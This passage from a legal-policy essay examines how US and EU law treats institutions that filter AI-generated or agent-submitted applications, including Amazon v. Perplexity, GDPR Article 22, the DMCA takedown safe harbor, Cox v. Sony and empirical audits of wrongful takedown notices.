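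In credit reporting, Congress created a duty to consider submissions and included a rule for screening them. When a consumer disputes an item in her credit file, section 611 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the credit bureau to investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. The bureau may stop if it reasonably determines that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, but it must notify her within five business days, give its reasons and list what information it still needs. If the bureau willfully violates these rules, she can recover her actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, and possibly punitive damages. Credit repair companies have long sent template disputes in bulk for their clients, a problem that resembles agentic flooding. Federal regulations are more lenient with lenders, who supply the data, and let them ignore a dispute sent to them directly if a credit repair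 company prepared it, even if the complaint is valid.

Hiring carries the largest financial risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment practices that disproportionately exclude people of a particular race, sex, religion or national origin, even if the employer meant no harm. A lawsuit goes through up to three stages:

1. The applicant shows that a specific practice, such as rejecting AI-written cover letters, causes the disparity.
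2. The employer must prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally useful but less discriminatory method.

Isley and colleagues found a gap between the essays of international and domestic applicants. If an employer rejected everyone flagged as using AI and had the same gap between two national-origin groups, it would let through 30.7% of one group and 61.4% of the other, a ratio of one half. Federal enforcement agencies' 1978 guidelines generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A publisher might persuade a court that unaided writing is part of the job, but a warehouse would find that difficult. Applicants who win in court can recover back pay, but other damages under Title VII require intentional discrimination.

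Disability and age discrimination laws create similar risks, and vendors can share them. In Mobley v. Workday, a man over 40 sued Workday, which sells hiring software, after employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

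No general federal statute gives Americans the right to have a human make decisions about them. Some local rules cover particular uses of automated tools. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates.

Competition law rarely requires a company to admit anyone. The Supreme Court confirmed in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) that even a monopolist may generally choose whom it deals with. Agreements among competitors to exclude someone are riskier, so ten retailers that jointly blocked one company's agent would be more exposed to lawsuits than one retailer acting alone.

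Banks come closer to having a duty to admit software. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires them to give consumers their own account data on request, and the act's definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for an individual. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules in 2024, then reopened them in 2025, including who counts as a representative. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rules while it reconsiders them. Section 1033 gives an agent no right to open an account or apply for a loan.

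In one case, American judges made a website let software in. LinkedIn had blocked hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles, and in 2017 a federal judge ordered LinkedIn to remove the barriers, accepting that hiQ might otherwise go out of business. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019 and again in 2022. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the district court eventually found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

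### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the best-known lawsuit over AI agents, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user, including inside her Amazon account. Ropes & Gray report that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in Comet's user-agent string, the line of text in which a browser names itself. Doing so would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

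On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Four days later Amazon sued in federal court in Northern California, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser disguised itself as Google Chrome while its agents entered private customer accounts and made purchases (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying (Insurance Journal, 2025).

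Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a plaintiff suing under the federal law must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or in excess of it, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

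On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whatever its customers had allowed. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), supported that view by holding that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have consented, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney still considered the question close, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The order would have barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems, but the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

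On 4 August 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction. The judges concluded that Perplexity never entered Amazon's computers, because only the browser on the user's own computer exchanges data with Amazon. When a user asks Comet's assistant for a product, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

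Amazon argued that the assistant's actions still counted as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. The judges disagreed. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, and they held that this person was the user and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, because Amazon's reading might have made ordinary customers criminals. The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak, including its concern that the assistant might not pick the best price.

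ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization, whether Amazon had suffered the required loss, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would be accessing the site itself. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon from there might well be treated differently. The judges also took no position on tort claims, and in a footnote they preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service.

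Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), a software trade association backed the request, arguing that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for what its agent does. The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling rested on how Comet works, so a different account of the facts could revive the anti-hacking claims. The timeline in Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), updated on 29 November, lists no later ruling.

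The decision removed one legal means of stopping agents, but it did not give anyone a right to bring an agent onto a website. In September, Amazon still blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said that the agent cannot see passwords. Customers who sent Muse to shop got a message that an unauthorized agent was breaching the conditions they had agreed to.

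The ruling may also shift risk onto those customers. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the user, since she is the one who accesses the site. Amazon is unlikely to sue a shopper, but it can easily close her account. A benefits office has less freedom, because it generally cannot use its website's terms to add a condition for benefits that the legislature never enacted.

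### The European Union

Europeans have a more direct claim against automated screening. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It would normally cover a filter that discards benefit claims or job applications unread, and recital 71 gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. It probably would not cover a magazine's filter, because having a submission go unread is less serious.

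The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

A decision may still count as automated under the GDPR if a clerk approves whatever the software recommends. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was a decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same logic, an AI detector's score could count as a decision if staff almost always followed it. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm they can prove, including distress as well as financial loss. Regulators can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

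National law often adds a duty to accept submissions. In Germany, section 20 of Book X of the Social Code forbids a benefits authority to refuse to accept an application within its remit because it considers the application inadmissible or unfounded. If the authority does not decide within six months, section 88 of the Social Courts Act generally lets the applicant sue for a decision. Housing benefit normally starts from the month of the application, so the woman could recover her three lost months if she could prove that it arrived. Germany's right to petition is also stronger than that of the United States. The Federal Constitutional Court has held that the recipient of a petition must accept it, examine it and tell the sender how it was handled.

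Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to give a user reasons when it removes or demotes their content or suspends their account for breaking its rules. Deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as bulk spam, is exempt. Article 20 requires platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints about these decisions for six months and not to decide the complaints solely by automated means. Article 54 lets users claim compensation for breaches. These rules protect someone whose post a platform mistakes for AI spam, or whose account it closes because they used an agent, but they do not require a shop to let the agent in.

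Some EU rules require companies to admit outside software. Under the second Payment Services Directive, banks must let licensed providers see accounts and start payments at the customer's request. A bank can refuse only for objective, documented reasons linked to unauthorized or fraudulent access, and it must normally tell the customer. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give users, and third parties they authorize, continuous access to the users' data. In the Android Auto case (2025), the Court of Justice held that a dominant company may break competition law by refusing to make its platform work with another company's app, if it built the platform for outside apps. The company can still refuse on security grounds.

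### Does legal uncertainty deter good filtering?

Institutions can reasonably complain about this patchwork. An office that wants to limit repeat applications or send suspicious ones to a slower queue cannot always tell whether a court would approve, and during a surge it doesn't have time for the legal reviews that Schmitz and colleagues recommend.

The counterargument is that uncertainty also deters careless filtering. An employer that does not know how a court would view its software has a reason to test it, keep records and let staff check rejections. A rule that removed the uncertainty for everyone would also remove that reason.

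Invented figures show how the two arguments fit together. Suppose an office can read everything, run a careless filter that discards submissions without notice, or run a careful filter with notices and human review. Its expected legal cost is the chance of losing in court multiplied by the bill. For an office with real exposure, suppose that cost is $600,000 a year with the careless filter and $100,000 with the careful one. For an office with slight exposure, suppose the figures are $60,000 and $10,000. The safe harbor covers only the careful filter.

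| Total yearly cost | Read everything | Careless filter | Careful filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost alone | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Real exposure, no protection | $250,000 | $650,000 | $300,000 |
| Real exposure, safe harbor | $250,000 | $650,000 | $200,000 |
| Slight exposure, no protection | $250,000 | $110,000 | $210,000 |
| Slight exposure, safe harbor | $250,000 | $110,000 | $200,000 |
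| Immunity | $250,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

If the office faces substantial liability and has no safe harbor, it reads everything, because even the careful filter is too risky. Institutions complain about this situation, and a safe harbor fixes it. If the office faces only slight liability, it chooses the careless filter with or without a safe harbor. Immunity makes the careless filter the cheapest choice for every office.

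The institutions' argument also depends on how much legal risk careful filtering carries. If its expected legal cost were below $50,000, the office would adopt the careful filter without any help. There is little evidence that unclear law deters governments, because Schmitz and colleagues' dataset covers how governments responded to surges but not why others held back. Private institutions seem less deterred, judging by the NeurIPS rejections, which normally could not be appealed.

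### Where the exposure is real

Employers, benefits offices and courts are the most exposed, though a successful claim costs each of them something different.

| Institution | Main claims | What a claimant can win | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Discrimination law, GDPR | Back pay, sometimes damages, for large groups | High |
| Benefits offices | Due process, duty to accept applications, GDPR | A reopened file, often back payments, sometimes damages | High |
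| Courts | Access to courts, filing rules, disability law | An accepted filing or a new decision, rarely damages | High for orders, low for money |
| Banks, lenders and credit bureaus | Financial statutes | Statutory damages or action by a regulator | Moderate |
| Agencies making regulations | Duty to consider comments | A regulation set aside | Moderate |
| Large platforms in the EU | Digital Services Act | Reasons, a review, compensation | Moderate |
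| Journals, shops and most other websites | Contract, consumer protection | A refund or small damages | Slight |

The exchange a safe harbor offers is clearest in hiring. Employers could owe substantial damages, so protection from them might persuade employers to notify applicants and review rejections. But it could also weaken discrimination law, which does much to keep their filters fair.

American law already rules out most damages against public bodies, so a safe harbor that only blocked damages would often give them little reason to accept its conditions. A safe harbor that also barred court orders to consider a submission would remove the main protection that applicants and litigants have. A statute could not remove claims under the Constitution. In Europe, where compensation is easier to claim, a country could write the conditions into the national law that Article 22 of the GDPR already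 requires for automated decisions, provided that the safeguards are adequate.

Most private websites can refuse agents today with almost no legal risk. In the United States, federal law already protects online services that filter content, and more broadly than a safe harbor would. A safe harbor would therefore give these websites almost no reason to meet its conditions, so lawmakers who want them to treat agents' users better would first have to create a legal duty.

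## How does the copyright safe harbor work, and why does it favor removal?

Most private websites can refuse AI agents at almost no legal risk. Internet companies in the 1990s, however, faced a real possibility that courts would hold them liable for their users' copyright infringements, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. They persuaded Congress to include safe harbors, now section 512 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Many countries have since adopted similar rules, some under trade agreements with the United States. The rules also give a host (a site that stores users' material) a strong reason to remove whatever someone complains about.

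### Who qualifies

Section 512 has separate safe harbors for carrying internet traffic, storing temporary copies, hosting users' material and linking to material elsewhere. Almost any website that stores uploads can qualify as a host. To be protected, it must tell its users that it closes the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and reasonably carry out that policy. It must name a contact for complaints on its website and in a Copyright Office directory, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. If it learns that a particular file infringes, it must remove the file even if nobody has complained.

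Because a host does not have to search for infringing files, Ochoa explains, courts have held that it loses protection only if it knew of specific infringements. If general awareness that some users infringe were enough, every host would have to search.

A rights holder cannot recover damages, costs or legal fees from a host that meets the safe harbor's conditions. A court can still order the host to block particular material or close particular accounts.

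A host that ignores one valid notice generally loses protection only for the file named in the notice, but a host without a working policy on repeat infringers loses protection for everything its users did while it lacked one.

### From notice to restoration

Suppose a teacher posts a recorded lecture that includes twenty seconds of a film, which US law may well allow as fair use. The film studio sends the host a notice. The notice must be in writing, be signed by someone authorized to act for the copyright owner, identify the film and the lecture, and include contact details. The sender must also state that the information is accurate and that she believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. The penalty of perjury applies to her claim to represent the owner but not to her claim that the lecture infringes.

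An incomplete notice does not count as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. But if it identifies the film and the lecture and includes contact details, it can count against the host unless the host promptly tries to contact the sender or help her complete it.

After receiving a valid notice, the host must remove the lecture or block access to it "expeditiously". The statute sets no deadline in hours or days, so a cautious host has reason to act before investigating the claim.

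The host must also take reasonable steps to tell the teacher promptly that it has removed her lecture. She can reply with a counter-notice, in which she states under penalty of perjury that she believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake. She must give her name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards her reply to the studio. Unless the studio sues her, the host must restore the lecture 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, so the lecture is offline for at least two weeks even if she replies immediately.

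The host never has to decide whether the lecture is fair use. If the studio and the teacher still disagree after the counter-notice, the studio has to sue.

### Protection for removing too much

Subsection (g) also protects a host from liability to anyone for removing material in good faith because someone claimed that it infringed, or because infringement was apparent, even if the material turns out to be lawful. When a host removes a user's material after a notice, it keeps this protection only if it tells the user and handles any counter-notice as the statute requires.

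A host that skips those steps still has its safe harbor against the studio. Only the teacher could sue it for skipping them, and she would usually have to argue that it broke its contract with her. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) point out in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* that a user would have to sue to get material restored, and that many hosts try to rule out such suits in their terms of service. The threat of a suit therefore usually gives hosts little reason to follow the steps that protect users.

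The duty to tell the user also covers fewer cases than the protection does, because it applies only when a host removes a user's own material in response to a notice. Subsection (g) protects a search engine that drops a link, or a host that deletes a file that looks plainly infringing on its own initiative, without requiring either to tell anyone. An institution that screens submissions nearly always acts on its own initiative. If lawmakers copied subsection (g) word for word, the institution could discard an application in good faith, never inform the applicant, and keep its protection.

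The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 introduced similar safe harbors but, as Urban and colleagues note, did not require notice to the user or a counter-notice procedure. Large platforms in the EU had no general duty to give users reasons for a removal until the Digital Services Act.

### The arithmetic of a doubtful notice

Suppose the host doubts the studio's notice. It estimates a 5% chance that the notice is valid and a 1% chance that the studio would sue over a valid notice. These percentages are invented. It puts the damages at $30,000, the top of the ordinary range of $750 to $30,000 per work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

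If the host keeps the lecture online, its expected cost is 0.05 × 0.01 × $30,000, or $15. If it removes the lecture, its expected cost is close to zero, because subsection (g) protects it from liability to the teacher. The host will therefore remove a lecture it believes is 95% likely to be lawful, unless the lecture is worth more than $15 to it. If the lecture earns the host $1 in advertising, the host gains by keeping it only if the chance that the notice is valid is below about 0.33%.

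A rights holder could also argue that ignoring a notice was willful infringement, for which damages can reach $150,000 per work. The expected cost of keeping the lecture would then rise to as much as $75.

The host could also investigate. If an employee who costs $30 an hour can settle the question in ten minutes, checking costs $5. That is cheaper than keeping the lecture unchecked, but removing it without checking is free, so the host removes it.

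Now suppose that the law let users sue over wrongful removal, and that 1% of wrongly removed users won $1,600 each.

| Expected cost to the host | Keep unchecked | Remove unchecked | Check, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal protected | $15 | $0 | $5 |
| Users can sue over removal | $15 | $15.20 | $5 |

When wrongly removing material and wrongly leaving it up are both expensive, a host's cheapest choice is to check each notice. The second row also helps explain why hosts wanted subsection (g). Without it, they would risk a lawsuit whatever they did and would have to pay staff to judge each notice.

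The calculation leaves out a host's other reasons to keep material online, such as its reputation with users. These reasons evidently matter, because hosts with the same legal protection have behaved very differently.

### Classic, Auto and Plus

Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts, search services and notice senders, and sorted the services into three groups. Most were "DMCA Classic" services, which received relatively few notices and had people review them. "DMCA Auto" services received huge numbers of machine-generated notices and processed them largely by machine. "DMCA Plus" services went further than the statute requires, usually to manage similarly large numbers of notices.

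Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to *The Rise of the Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015). Automated notices overwhelmed small legal teams, and since ignoring a valid one could bring large statutory damages, the safest course was to remove everything the notices listed. Some companies did that, while others used software to pick out the riskiest notices for human review.

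Google removed 97.5% of the material that rights holders complained about, at the low end for companies that received large numbers of automated notices. Some Classic services, whose staff often looked closely at the material, rejected more than half of their notices. The gap shows that the law allowed hosts to reject notices, and that some did so when they had few enough to read. It doesn't measure how many removals were wrong, because the two groups received different kinds of complaints.

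The Plus services added several kinds of measures:

- Some filtered uploads by comparing them with a database of copyrighted works. YouTube's Content ID works this way and also lets rights holders earn money from matching videos.
- Some blocked new copies of a file they had already removed, a practice known as staydown.
- Some gave "trusted" senders special takedown privileges or signed private agreements with them.

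The safe harbor required none of these measures. In a case against the video site Veoh, a federal appeals court held that a host did not have to stop users from reposting removed files. Companies adopted the measures partly to avoid conflict with rights holders and partly to regain some control over disputes on their own sites.

When a filter blocks a video during upload, no rights holder has sent a notice. The statute's duty to inform the user and process a counter-notice therefore does not apply, and the user depends on whatever appeal the company chooses to offer.

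Small services fared worst, and some gave rights holders direct access to their systems to remove material themselves. Many Classic services worried that large numbers of automated notices would force them to buy systems they could not afford, or that filtering would become standard practice. Karaganis and Urban saw this as a barrier to new competitors, because a large company could more easily afford the cost. They also reported that rights holders tried to turn each concession into an industry norm that courts might later adopt.

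A screening safe harbor could have the same effect if it required institutions to use "industry standard" filters. Large publishers and their vendors would then set the standard in practice, and a journal with one part-time editor would have to buy their software or go without protection. Automated filing and automated screening might also each lead to more of the other, as automated notices and automated removal did.

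### The same reasoning at the benefits office

An office that receives a housing application can make a similar calculation. If a caseworker who costs $45 an hour needs twenty minutes to read it, reading it costs $15. Refusing it unread costs nothing if the office is immune from liability.

The office's incentive to refuse applications is stronger than the host's incentive to remove files. The host faces a tiny chance of a large bill, while the office is certain to spend $15 on every application it reads. The host also saves money only by removing files that somebody has complained about, whereas the office saves by refusing any application, even an obviously valid one. Officials have other motives, and a journal needs papers to publish, but cost alone gives them no reason to read what they receive.

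If wrongly refused applicants can sue, the office's incentive to read applications depends heavily on whether those applicants find out. Suppose 90% of applications are valid, 1% of wrongly refused applicants bring a successful claim, and each claim costs the office $2,000. Refusing an application costs $18 on average, so reading it is cheaper. If the office discards applications silently and only one wrongly refused applicant in 1,000 brings a successful claim, the average cost of refusing falls to $1.80. A duty to notify applicants can change how the office treats even people who never complain.

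Unlike the benefits office, a host handling a copyright claim acts on a complaint from an outsider, who has to identify a particular file, sign the complaint and risk a penalty for lying. If the user objects, the host restores the file unless the outsider sues. At the benefits office, the office's own filter generates the complaint, and the office both rules on it and saves the $15. There is no outside complainant to whom the office could forward a counter-notice.

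Congress made rights holders identify infringing files because they know what they own. The office can only guess who wrote a letter, but it does know its own rules, so a safe harbor could reasonably require it to tell the applicant which rule her application broke.

The waiting period makes no sense at the benefits office either, because its purpose is to give a rights holder time to sue before the file reappears. When an applicant objects to a refusal, no third party needs time to go to court, and the office need only read her application to put it back in the queue the same day. Delay also does more harm here, because the applicant has no other benefits office to turn to, while the teacher can post her lecture on another site in the meantime.

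### Cox v. Sony

In 2026 the US Supreme Court removed much of the liability behind one of the copyright safe harbors. Cox Communications sells internet access, so it had no files to take down, but it still needed a reasonable policy on repeat infringers to qualify for protection. Ochoa recounts that in 2013 and 2014 Sony and other record companies sent Cox over 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music. Cox's 13-step policy began with polite requests and ended with disconnection. Over those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

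In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and could not use the safe harbor. A jury later awarded the record companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, just under $100,000 each. The appeals court threw out one of the two grounds for the verdict and ordered a new trial on damages, but it upheld the finding of contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe.

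The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven joined the majority opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas. The majority held that a company that provides a service is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to infringe with it. A rights holder can prove that intent in two ways, by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Continuing to serve particular subscribers while knowing that they infringe is not enough.

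Sony argued that this reading would leave the safe harbor with no effect, since Congress would not have written conditions for escaping liability unless it assumed internet providers could be liable. The majority answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability". Under Section 512, failing to qualify for a safe harbor must not count against a company's other defenses. The conditions are therefore optional, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them.

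Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but on narrower grounds. She reasoned that notices identifying a household's connection don't show which household member, or neighbor using the Wi-Fi, infringed, so they could not prove that Cox meant to help a particular infringer. She would have left open liability for companies that knowingly aid infringement. In her view, the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence" because internet providers no longer face a realistic prospect of liability, whatever they do about infringement.

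Sotomayor is probably right about internet access providers. Van der Sar, in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*, reports that the repeat-infringer cases against other providers have been dropped, and that RCN has asked a court to dismiss what it calls the last one by the major labels. Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, called the speed of the Court's change to the law "shocking", according to Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court’s ‘Shocking’ Cox Opinion* (2026). She later suggested to senators that the change had altered providers' incentives to curb infringement, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, replies that the Court did not tell providers to ignore infringement.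 That is true, but they now have little legal reason to act on it. It is not yet clear how many will relax their policies, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look into it.

Ochoa expects hosts, however, to keep their takedown procedures, because they can still be liable for infringing directly, or vicariously if they profit from infringement they could control. Neither claim requires proof of intent. But hosts may have less reason to remove material. If the decision meant a host would lose only one in ten of the lawsuits in the earlier example, the expected cost of keeping the lecture would fall from $15 to $1.50.

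Cox is a real example of a safe harbor whose conditions lost their force because little liability remained to avoid. The repeat-infringer rule has the same wording for video hosts and internet providers, but it hardly matters to the providers while still mattering to the hosts.

Cox also shows that courts can take away the underlying liability long after lawmakers have written the conditions. To guard against this, Goldstein (2026), in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, proposes that courts treat the practices that grew up under the safe harbors as the standard of reasonable behavior, so that they would still count in a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could make some of the conditions mandatory. Lawmakers who want every benefits office to tell people when it discards their applications could likewise make notice a duty with its own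 penalty, as well as a condition of the safe harbor.

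## How much lawful material has notice and takedown removed?

Section 512 makes removal the safer choice for a host that doubts a notice, so hosts probably remove a good deal of lawful material, but nobody has measured how much. Most hosts keep the notices they receive private, and the file named in a notice is often gone by the time a researcher reads the notice. The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) called it surprising how little anyone knew about the system after nearly two decades.

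Researchers have measured things that are easier to observe than the total amount of lawful material removed. Some read a sample of notices and check each one against the file it targets. Others post a clearly lawful text, complain about it, and see whether the host takes it down. A few follow a group of files or users and count what disappears. These studies support only a rough answer. Professional bulk senders mostly target infringing files, amateur complainants often don't, and hosts frequently act on unfounded complaints.

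### Reading the notices

Most audits of notices rely on Lumen (formerly Chilling Effects), an archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the complaints they receive. In an early audit, published in 2006, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter read all 876 notices that reached the archive between January 2002 and August 2005, when people still sent most notices individually. According to Urban and colleagues, nearly 10% failed to meet the statute's formal requirements. Another 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim, such as whether the use was fair or whether copyright covered the material.

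In a review of research on over-removal (the removal of lawful material), the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that the notices to Google in that audit were ones Google had acted on, so the doubtful ones led to real removals. The review also lists a 2004 study in which the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, examined 320 copyright and trademark complaints and judged that 47% made weak claims or targeted speech with an important legal defense.

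By 2013 software was sending most of the notices. Urban and colleagues collected every notice in the archive from May to October of that year. The 288,675 notices contained 108 million requests, because one notice can list hundreds of web addresses. The researchers randomly sampled 1,826 requests and, with a team of law students, compared each one with the page it targeted. Google's web search received 99.8% of the 108 million requests. When Google granted a request, it removed a link from its search results, but the page stayed online.

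In the sample, 28.4% of requests had some feature that cast doubt on their validity. In 4.2%, the target clearly didn't match the work that the sender named, which implies roughly 2 to 7 million such requests in the full set. Some of these errors came from crude word matching. BPI, the British record industry's trade association, complained about the film *The House of Usher* to protect the singer Usher's work. An agency working for HBO mistook the comedy *New Girl* for HBO's *Girls*. Some agencies also failed to update their lists of targets. MarkMonitor, for example, sent over 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had shut down in 2012.

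The researchers drew a separate sample from Google Image Search, which received only about 33,000 requests in those six months. Individuals and small businesses sent most of them, usually without an agent, and often targeted social media, personal websites and blogs. Of the 1,732 requests in this sample, 70.2% were doubtful. One woman in Sweden sent 52.9% of the sample, and none of her requests was a genuine copyright complaint. She mostly wanted Google to hide message board posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. Of the other senders' requests, 36.8% were doubtful.

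The automated senders and the individuals made different mistakes:

| Possible problem | Web search | Image search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Sender didn't identify the work or the target properly | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Use may be fair | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Claim may fall outside copyright | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Target is a different work | 4.2% | not reported |
| Sender may not own the copyright | not reported | 6.1% |
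| Target may be out of copyright | not reported | 1% |
| Any problem | 28.4% | 36.8% |

Some requests had more than one problem and the figures are rounded, so the rows don't add up exactly to the totals. In the image sample, people often asked Google to remove photographs of themselves for privacy reasons. A French theme park company wanted a picture removed because it no longer matched the company's branding. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a peer-reviewed version of the research, gives a slightly higher doubtful share of web search requests, 31%.

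Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren found a similar contrast in a 2018 study of 9,890 requests, taken from Lumen, that asked Google to remove pages under Israel's .il domain. The Stanford review reports that 66% of the requests didn't concern copyright, and that most of these came from one person complaining about damage to reputation. Of the copyright complaints, at least 88% targeted clear infringement, 5% targeted material that was probably lawful, and the rest were uncertain. The share of sound requests is about 30% if the non-copyright requests are counted and about 88% if they are excluded.

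### From doubtful notices to lost files

These percentages overstate the loss of lawful material in some respects. The most common fault in the web search sample, found in 10.6% of requests, was vagueness. The sender pointed to a page, typically a list of search results, and the reviewers had difficulty telling which item was supposed to infringe, though that item may well have been pirated.

A takedown request that names the wrong work can still target an infringing copy. In a complaint about a song called "Change of Heart", BPI reported a file-sharing link for an episode of *How I Met Your Mother*. BPI had no authority to complain about the episode, but whoever shared it probably had no right to do so either.

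At most 13.8% of the web search requests had a fault that could mean the target was lawful (a different work, a possible fair use, or a claim outside copyright). The true share of lawful targets was probably much lower, since more than two thirds of all requests in the sample were aimed at file-sharing and file search sites.

The method also missed some errors. In 26% of cases, the reviewers couldn't examine the targeted material, usually because it was no longer online, and they presumed the request valid unless something suggested otherwise.

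An audit of notices also doesn't show what the recipient did. If Google's overall compliance rate of 97.5% applied to the sample, and every refusal fell on a doubtful request, Google would still have granted about 26 of the 28 doubtful requests in every hundred. Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google's URL takedown requests are invalid* draws the same inference.

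This inference is reasonable but loose. Google says that it refuses requests that give too little information or target a fair use, and Lumen doesn't receive every refused request. Some requests that Google processed also removed nothing. Google told the US Copyright Office in 2017 that a substantial number of requests concerned addresses that had never been in its search index, according to comments quoted by Neowin.

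The 2016 research on hosts, where removal takes down the file itself, relies only on the companies' own accounts. According to WILMap's summary, *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), most of the smaller hosts said they took material down even when unsure about the claim.

### Complaining about lawful texts on purpose

In a planted test, researchers choose the text themselves, so they know it is lawful. The Stanford review describes three such tests. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers in the Netherlands and posted a famous 19th-century political essay, long out of copyright. It then used different contact details to complain that the essay infringed copyright. Seven of the ten providers removed it. Because the sample is small, the result is compatible with anywhere from about a third to over nine tenths of Dutch providers removing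 such material.

Researchers at Oxford tried the same thing with John Stuart Mill's discussion of press freedom in *On Liberty* (1859). A British provider removed the text without question. An American provider asked the complainant for the statements the DMCA requires, including one under penalty of perjury. Because the test covered only one provider per country, it can't show whether the law or a particular employee made the difference.

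Accounts of the experiment also differ. Erickson and Kretschmer, who reviewed the research for the British copyright center CREATe in 2021, say providers removed the material in nearly all cases. In the Stanford account, the American provider's demand gave a false complainant a reason to give up, but that isn't evidence that anyone at the provider read the text more carefully.

In India, Rishabh Dara sent several companies increasingly unreasonable complaints and documented their responses. Some removed material on plainly invalid legal grounds, and some also removed material he hadn't complained about.

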